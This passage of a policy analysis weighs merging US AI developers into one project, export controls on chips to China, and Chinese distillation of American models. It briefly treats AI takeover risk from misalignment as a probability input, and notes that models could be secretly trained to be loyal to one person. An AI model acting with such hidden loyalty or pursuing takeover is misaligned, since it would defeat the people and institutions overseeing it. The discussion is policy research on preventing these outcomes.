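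However, a Chinese merger could concentrate only the chips China has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because it lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. China would probably still need smuggled chips and wafers. Davidson and Hadshar accept that if China doesn't have enough compute to compete, an American merger might increase the American lead.

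A rival could erase the lead by stealing the leader's newest model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and China might attack earlier, before the project's defences were ready. If the project grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. They see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, but add that they are not security experts.

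### Would one project be faster, and would it stop?

Private investors had no reason to fund what the Manhattan Project built, but AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to build better models. They also try different methods and copy the ones that work for competitors, whereas a single project would have less evidence for choosing between methods. The best-run of five companies is also likely to be better managed than one organisation put together by the government. A merged project could therefore end up slower than the current leader, despite having more chips. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the extra chips would add only a limited lead. Each step up in capability needs several times more compute, so, according to ChinaTalk, a country that gives up much of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. By the same reasoning, a project that doubles its compute also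 gains less than one might expect.

Merging would make a pause simpler to carry out. One project can stop when its leaders decide to, whereas five companies need an agreement or a law, and inspectors to check that they all comply. Teams inside the project might still compete, but they could not take each other's customers.

The leaders might find that decision politically impossible. If Congress pays for a project to beat China, a director who wants to stop for seven months has to explain why China should be allowed to catch up. Davidson and Hadshar think this could make the United States less likely to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. Officials under both Trump and Biden have thought in these terms. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration tried to restrict China's access to chips partly out of a belief that the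 first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

A merger would also end the race to the top that Amodei describes and remove rivals' reasons to examine each other's models. Davidson and Hadshar do not know whether these benefits of competition outweigh the pressure to cut corners. But they argue that a merger should be compared with several regulated companies, and that regulation could remove much of the harm from racing without a merger.

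### Concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. They tentatively guess that it would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have the country's most capable models to itself. No competitor would force it to sell them, so other people and businesses would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, because the president would have to divide limited attention among them. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody trained the models to be secretly loyal to a particular person. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country.

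Congress could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would last. A company with competitors has to sell access to its models to survive, but a monopoly does so only while its rules require it. A powerful project might be able to ignore or change those rules. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project for similar reasons, though it concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

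Whether a merger is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of the takeover risk but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 8 percent should oppose the merger, because it would lower that risk by less than two points. Someone who puts it at 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed race, should support the merger, because it would lower the risk by fifteen points. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk by much, because they expect it to intensify the race with China.

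Their view that regulation could curb the domestic race looks weaker than it did in 2024. They listed it as one of the things they might be wrong about, and two years later there is still no federal law requiring American developers to slow down.

Some people support planning a merger now because they think one will happen anyway, and would rather have a well-designed project than a hasty one. Davidson and Hadshar agree that early planning would be better if a merger were certain, but they don't think it is. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI costs $10 billion to build and earns $25 billion, two companies can each build it, split the revenue and make a profit. The government can also get involved through defence contracts without owning or merging the companies.

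The remaining route to a single project is for one company to improve its own AI so fast that nobody can compete. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals could never be more than about a year behind. A year is still far longer than any company's recent lead, so the rule would not stop a company from using its lead for safety.

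### One project for pretraining only

Davidson has proposed a design that would end the domestic race without giving one organisation control of everything built on AI. A single project would do all the pretraining, test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and do the further training needed for those tests and for AI research. The law would forbid it from doing anything else, and outsiders would monitor it closely.

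More than five private companies would then adapt the project's models for particular uses and compete to sell them. The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public or spend huge profits on lobbying. Since only the project could increase the compute used in pretraining, no other American developer could pressure it to move faster.

The design has two weak points. Much recent progress has come from training after pretraining, so the companies could still race to turn the same base model into a more dangerous one unless the rules limited that training too. The project would also keep the AI systems that do AI research, which are the ones most likely to speed up progress. Banning the project from selling products would do little to restrain it if monitors could not stop it from using those systems. Davidson himself says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably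 limit the project's power.

An international version might also restrain foreign rivals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and prevents the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits, so they would have less reason to steal its models or race against it. If China joined, the project's pause would no longer have to end when the national lead ran out. But such a project would need an agreement between the United States and China, and governments that could reach one might be able to slow down without merging their developers.

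### Regulating several companies instead

The main American proposals of 2026 keep the companies separate. The commitments in the White House Accord apply to each company individually, as would Amodei's waiting period and the compute cap proposed by Larsen and Dean. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which the AI Futures Project discusses, asking the government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research.

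The nearest thing to a national AI project is Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. It is a plan for OpenAI's data centres, so it does not pool the compute of competing developers. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) contrasts it with the Apollo programme, in which the government was both customer and financial backer. Stargate aimed to raise $500 billion over four years from private investors alone. When OpenAI's cash flow forecasts changed, it and Oracle abandoned an expansion of nearly a gigawatt at the flagship site in Texas. A government project would have more reliable funding, but it would depend on Congress to keep paying.

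Congress can tighten, loosen or repeal a common rule as evidence comes in, but undoing a merger would mean dividing staff, chips and models among new companies, against the wishes of an organisation that might be very powerful by then. A rule also keeps rival companies that can expose each other's failures. But it needs inspectors at every company, and it adds nothing to the seven-month lead, whereas a successful merger might add a few months. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which the companies stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model.

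### If China pools its compute and the United States does not

Keeping American companies separate could be risky if China merges its own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total compute matters less than how much of it one developer can use. It estimates that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run on xAI's roughly 100,000 chips in Memphis, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to 500,000 and beyond. Keeping up would be harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with less compute can therefore still build a competitive model, though it cannot run that model as widely or try as many approaches.

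Parrack lists a Chinese merger among the objections to his view that the United States has room to slow down. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. A merger would shrink that smaller advantage, by an amount that depends on how China's chips are divided now. If the leading Chinese developer has a quarter of them, the American company has about 0.9 times China's total and would fall slightly behind after a merger. If the Chinese developer has half, the American company has 1.75 times China's total and would stay ahead.

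Parrack also estimates that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier company could match it with a small fraction of its own. On his figure of 3.5 to one, matching it would take 57 percent of the American company's compute in the first case and 29 percent in the second. The fraction is small only if one Chinese developer already has most of the country's chips, in which case a merger would add little to what that developer can do.

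So the objection is strongest if China's compute is now spread among many developers. Even then, the United States would not have to merge first. A Chinese merger on that scale would be hard to hide, and the American government could respond by having other companies rent chips to the leader, which would pool compute without combining the companies. The response would take time, though, because American developers use different kinds of chips and would have to adapt their software to run on each other's.

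## Export controls as a way to lengthen the national lead

Export controls would lengthen the national lead by leaving Chinese developers with fewer chips, whereas a merger would do so by giving one American project more. Export controls require no agreement among American companies, and the United States has used them against China for years.

### From chips to months

A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models, which puts it behind. It also runs fewer experiments, so it discovers improvements more slowly and falls further behind each year.

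The delay from smaller training runs is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a follower with equally good methods has r times less compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

L = 12 × ln r / ln g

months. In January 2025, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed that a given level of capability became about four times cheaper to train each year. If companies also spend two and a half times as much each year, which is an assumption, effective compute grows tenfold. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one between the compute of the leading American and Chinese companies, the formula gives a lag of six and a half months. This is close to the measured lead, though partly by luck, since the inputs are rough and Chinese developers also copy American methods. Halving China's compute would add 3.6 months.

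The delay from slower research builds up over time. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that a developer would do research about 30 percent more slowly if it lost half its compute. If the developer relied entirely on its own research, the leader's lead over it would grow by another 3.6 months for every year the shortage lasted. The real figure would be smaller, because a follower gets some of its progress from the leader.

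### What China can buy and rent

The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which no other company makes. The Biden administration extended the controls to AI chips in October 2022.

| Date | Change in American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
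| October 2023 | It closes a gap that let Nvidia sell China a modified chip, the H800 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | It begins to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case |
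| November 2026 | It requires licences for data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Companies adapt to export rules, as Nvidia did with the H800. The 2022 controls restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the connection. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could train models despite the slower connection.

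The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The January rule capped shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers, and required tests in the United States and a 25 percent tariff. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

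Few of these chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and has restricted imports. In August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

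Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Amodei's essay put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 120,000.

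On November 17 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. The halt may not last, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, was out of office at the time and returned later that month. The administration has never allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China.

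The approved chips could greatly increase China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its compute, which puts China's total at about two million H100 equivalents. If the 900,000 approved chips are each about as powerful as an H100, they would increase that total by nearly half. By the formula above, that would cut the national lead by about two months.

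Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover renting out compute, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Under a new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of compute, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives as about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to obtain a licence or drop them. The rule also requires licences for sending chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

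The rule could fail in several ways. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems as well as training advanced models. The government will decide most applications case by case. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier called for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not.

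### Military reasons and safety reasons

Officials justify the controls on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying it wanted to stop others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten the country. The 2022 controls had a similar aim. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, recalls that officials also expected American power to grow if the leading AI companies and most of the data centres were in the United States. Kessler defended the H200 sales in January by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". None of these reasons involves slowing down, and an official who accepts them might want American companies to go faster.

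Amodei's January 2025 essay mostly gives the same kind of reason. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses and take a commanding lead. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He wrote in a footnote that the goal was to prevent authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance".

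He made the safety argument about a week later, in the ChinaTalk interview, and said it was the first time he had talked about it. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down on its own, but he also wanted time to guard against the dangers of American models. He argued that export controls could provide that time without letting China jump ahead, by creating "a margin between us and China". If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its systems safe. He added that the attempt might be futile.

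Amodei would use only a quarter of the lead, because he wants the United States to remain well ahead afterwards. A quarter of today's seven months is less than two months, about the same as a typical company lead. To get six months from a quarter of its lead, the United States would need a lead of two years, more than three times the present one.

Anthropic has since argued for the controls mainly on other grounds. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company to a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He opposed selling China the H200, about a week before Trump allowed it, and warned about China's military and the spread of authoritarian values. In January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons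 to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of American policy. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens the controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupts distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the second, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

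The paper describes the present lead as "at least several months". Some accounts give Anthropic's projected lead as six months, but that figure does not appear in the paper and is closer to the present lead.

The paper's safety argument differs from the one Amodei made to ChinaTalk. Anthropic says that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a long lead would relieve that pressure and give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. But Anthropic does not ask American companies in the paper to use any of the lead to slow down, and it wants them to lead in adoption and exports as well. Amodei did not publish a plan that combined tighter controls with a common slowdown until September 2026.

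A long national lead would relieve only the pressure from China. If Chinese developers fell two years behind, OpenAI would still have as much reason to worry about Anthropic.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter controls. Chinese developers sell models that do many of the same jobs for much less, and with fewer chips they would have trouble improving those models and serving customers. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and Huang argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's claims about Chinese chip production are consistent with other estimates. The projection of 12 to 24 months is harder to assess, because the paper does not explain how Anthropic arrived at it.

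### Have the controls slowed China down?

China cannot yet make enough chips to replace the ones it cannot buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips this year, compared with 6.9 million for the United States. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

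Chinese companies would have lagged in chipmaking even without export controls, but the controls seem to have held them back further. They lack extreme-ultraviolet machines and struggle to make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers call the shortage of compute a main obstacle and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said supplying China with restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic chose these statements to support its case, but BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute with no obvious stake in the dispute, also describes compute as scarce in China.

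But the national lead has not clearly grown since 2022. It averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025 and was five or six months in mid-2026. If the controls had steadily slowed Chinese developers, the lead should have grown.

One explanation is that China has found ways around the controls. *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 24 percent of its AI compute abroad and gets another 22 percent from smugglers. By these estimates, almost half of its AI compute comes through channels that the controls were supposed to close or failed to cover.

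Smuggling has been larger than Amodei expected in January 2025, when he wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but that even $10 billion is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 chips were smuggled, which would have cost about $13 billion at the price implied by his essay. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One American indictment alleges that a company sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China and showed an inspector dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

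Leaky controls could still have helped. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that a major American company had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and Parrack's more recent figure is a ratio of 3.5 to one. By the formula, that change would have added only one to three months to the lead, which would be hard to detect when the estimates vary by a month or two. Chhabra asked the senators where the United States would be without the controls, but nobody can answer that with data. The record is more consistent with the controls having preserved the lead than with their having lengthened it.

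The November rule is a better test because it targets a quarter of China's compute at once. The table uses the two relations from the start of this section and assumes that Chinese companies cannot replace the compute they lose.

| What China loses | Share of its compute | Months added by smaller training runs | Months added each year by slower research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 24% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
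| Rented and smuggled chips | 46% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If China lost only its rented chips, a seven-month lead at the end of 2026 would grow to between eleven and twelve months by the end of 2028. If it also lost its smuggled chips, the lead would reach almost seventeen months. Both figures are generous because they leave out what Chinese developers learn from American models, and because enforcement can stop new smuggling but cannot remove chips already in China. Based on these figures, the lower half of Anthropic's range seems possible with very good enforcement, but the upper half would require something more, such as an end to distillation.

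The rule seems likely to have some effect. The day after it took effect, a data centre operator in Malaysia that supplies Alibaba gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. Miller estimates that Chinese technology companies rent a fifth of the compute they use, and writes that this share could have grown to a third next year without the rule. However, Mint reports that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. The Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers abroad last year. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

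### China's own chip industry

Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they create a protected market for Huawei. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip, a Chinese company may order one from a domestic supplier instead, and that supplier can use the money to improve. China might then become self-sufficient sooner, and the United States would lose the ability to limit China's compute.

Anthropic replies that Beijing set out to build its own chip industry years before the controls, through the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund, and that large subsidies have not closed the gap. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports part of this reply. When the United States offered to sell the chip, China restricted imports to protect demand for its own products. Selling China more chips therefore does not persuade it to stop making its own, but it may still reduce what Chinese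 chipmakers earn, since Beijing let in some H200s when companies were short of compute.

Whether China's self-reliance in chips affects the time available for safety work depends on when dangerous models arrive. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, the controls lengthen the lead when it is needed, and China's progress afterwards matters much less. If dangerous models are still 15 years away, the controls may speed up China's chip industry without lengthening the lead when it is needed.

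### Efficiency and trust

A chip shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that DeepSeek's success shows that adaptation can make up for limited compute. It compares the chip controls with the Cold War controls that the United States and its allies placed on exports to Communist countries, which delayed those countries' access to technology but did not prevent it. That history is hardly an objection to using chip controls to gain time for safety work, because a delay is what lengthens the lead.

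Amodei responds to the DeepSeek example by arguing that more efficient methods help whoever has the most chips, since American companies can adopt them too and will use them to train better models on larger clusters. Anthropic adds that developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. By the formula, if methods improve fourfold a year, a developer with 3.5 times less compute needs methods about eleven months ahead of the leader's to train an equally good model. DeepSeek has been inventive, but nobody has shown that its methods are that far ahead.

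Efficiency may affect how countries use AI more than it affects who has the best model. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, partly because they lack compute. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that even successful limits on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI. American officials who judge the race by factories and robots might then feel behind and refuse to slow down, even if the United States had a two-year lead in frontier models.

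The controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. But days later Xi Jinping welcomed Trump to Shenzhen, and according to the Chinese account of their meeting, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI. Beijing hopes its good relations with Trump will prevent further controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The summit shows that the rule did not end the talks, though a promise to cooperate is easy to make.

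Anthropic expects a large lead to help talks, because it would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China, but Goldstein and Salib argue that a truce is more attractive to close rivals. The official reasons for the controls also make trust harder to build. If the United States says it restricts chips to stay ahead militarily, China has little reason to believe that American companies would use the extra months to make AI safer.

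### Who could use the extra months

Export controls do not change the gap between American companies, so Amodei's plan to spend six months of a two-year lead would require all of them to slow down together. He told ChinaTalk that this was easier to arrange than an agreement with China because American companies "can all be brought under the same law". Congress has not passed a law requiring such a slowdown.

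The controls may speed up the race among American companies. If data centres in Malaysia lose their Chinese customers, American companies are the most likely replacements, and they are short of places to build at home. Mint reports that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customer is ByteDance, wants at least 70 percent of its customers to be American by the middle of 2027. Operators may have to cut prices to fill their data centres. The chips in these data centres would then help American developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, while their lead over China grew.

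A longer national lead has one safety benefit even if American companies don't slow down. Chinese developers often release models that anyone can download, and users can remove the safeguards. The longer these models take to match the American frontier, the more time defenders have to prepare. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Five more months before a similar model became freely available would give many other organisations time to do the same. But American companies could spend those months building still more capable models, and they would have no more time than before to test and align them.

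## Whether Chinese developers slow when American ones do

A seven-month lead may allow more than seven months of delay if much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American companies. The lead measures how long ago American models were about as good as the best Chinese model is today, but a slowdown can last as long as Chinese developers need to cover the remaining distance. The calculations so far have put the limit at seven months by assuming that Chinese developers keep their speed whatever American ones do.

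### How followers draft

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for everything a trailing AI developer gains from the leader's work. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and keeps up with less effort.

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies now teach their models largely through reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they use more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower saves a lot of compute by training on the successful solutions and skipping most of the trial and error. When DeepSeek distilled its most powerful model into a small one, using 800,000 examples, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose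 from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, and the sellers often offer them to everyone else months later for much less. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a method from what a company has published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Followers also know better where to put their effort once they know that something can be done. They can also steal a model.

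If all the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. They could still learn from the models already on sale, so the benefit of following American companies would run out gradually. If any leading company kept going, Chinese developers could follow that one.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress has estimated that distillation gains China about 6.5 months, half the lead that American developers should have from their compute advantage. As ChinaTalk describes the method, the Institute starts with the fact that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, it concludes that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months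 ahead. It then estimates how much distillation reduces that lead, calibrating against the little evidence there is, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the other figures. A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months and a fourfold increase is worth about 6.5 months.

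The conversion from compute to months is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of capability falls. Weighting the capability levels by judgement gives a 60-fold fall per year, and taking the median gives 16-fold. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and no prospect of more would reach the leader's present level in about eight months at the 60-fold rate and twelve at the 16-fold rate. Some of the fall may come from distillation.

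The compute ratio matters even more, and published ratios differ widely. Parrack's ratios are 9 to 1 for the two countries and 3.5 to 1 for their leading companies. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 percent, or about 5 to 1. The table converts each ratio into a lead at 3.25 months per doubling and compares it with the measured lead of seven months.

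| Ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone (months) | Left for drafting to explain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Top developers in each country (Institute for Progress) | 13 | 6 |
| 9 | All AI compute in each country (Parrack) | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 5.3 | High-end compute in each country (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | One leading company in each country (Parrack) | 5.9 | None |

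The claim that distillation closes half the gap clearly depends on a ratio near 16. A ratio of 3.5 would imply that compute explains less than the whole lead and that drafting need not have recovered anything. That conclusion is too strong, because developers with less compute also do research more slowly, and the conversion may not fully account for this.

Parrack and the Institute get different ratios partly because they count different things. Parrack's 9 to 1 compares all the AI compute in each country, whoever uses it. His 3.5 to 1 compares the leading companies, and it is lower because the leading Chinese company has a larger share of its country's compute than the leading American company has of its own. The Institute compares groups of top developers. The two estimates probably also differ on how much compute Chinese developers have, because the difference in what they count cannot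 explain the whole gap. For the groups to differ by 16 to 1 while their leaders differ by 3.5 to 1, the United States would need about five companies as big as its leader, and one Chinese company would need nearly all the compute in its group. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and several start-ups all train models. 80,000 Hours also describes the Institute's 16 to 1 differently, as the ratio between the two countries as a whole.

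Other estimates of the effect of distillation are broadly similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than the Institute's 6.5 months, because it also includes cheaper data, theft and borrowed methods. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting.

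Several writers warn against giving distillation too much credit for Chinese progress. War on the Rocks attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and predicts that ending distillation would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* similarly cites published Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original. Both views are consistent with an estimate of 6.5 months, under which Chinese developers are still responsible for most of their progress.

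ByteDance has given up distilling other companies' models, which makes it a rare test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let the company surpass anyone. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of giving it up. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions a second possible motive, avoiding the White House's anger. Zhang's admission suggests that distillation matters even to a company with plenty of money and talent, but it does not show how many months such a company loses without it.

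AI Under Heaven observes that a Chinese equivalent arrives roughly four to six months after each new American model. This regular lag is weaker evidence of copying, because a steady compute disadvantage would also produce it.

### What a full stop would give

Suppose all American developers stop while they are seven months ahead and leave their existing models on sale. If Chinese developers can use those models to reach the frontier, they catch up in about seven months. This assumes that they have access to the best American model and can copy the last part of its ability as easily as the rest. The second assumption is probably wrong. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that distillation does not reproduce everything a leading model can do. But fast growth in Chinese developers' own compute could let them catch up sooner.

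Chinese developers would need up to 13 or 14 months to catch up with American ones if they had to rely on their own progress. Their present models are better than their compute alone would have produced, because they copy American ones. Without copying, they would spend six or seven months learning to make models that good, and then another seven closing the remaining gap. This estimate assumes that progress made by copying doesn't help later research. That is too pessimistic about China, because a good model can write code and produce training data even if it was made by copying.

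Both figures could also be right about the same stop. Chinese developers might catch up by month seven through copying, then slow down because nobody was ahead of them to copy, and take the lead only in month 13 or 14. American companies would have lost their lead halfway through the stop but not yet fallen behind.

The difference is larger if American companies slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, they would stay ahead for 14 months if Chinese developers kept their own speed. If Chinese developers mostly reproduce each American advance seven months later, they would slow to half speed too, and the gap would settle at three and a half months of full-speed progress. They would overtake only at about month 27, when their own compute would have taken them past the Americans without copying. This calculation assumes that a developer either copies or does original research, and one that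 did both would overtake sooner.

Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits a slowdown by American developers better than a complete stop, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

### How much copying there is, and whether it can be stopped

Most public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges, mostly on coding tasks. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected over 151 million of them in three months.

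Some of that elevenfold increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also has a stake in this, since it competes with these companies and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But Google and OpenAI have also reported distillation by Chinese companies. The messages' value to the Chinese companies is less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the first three disclosed campaigns probably had a very mixed impact, and notes that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

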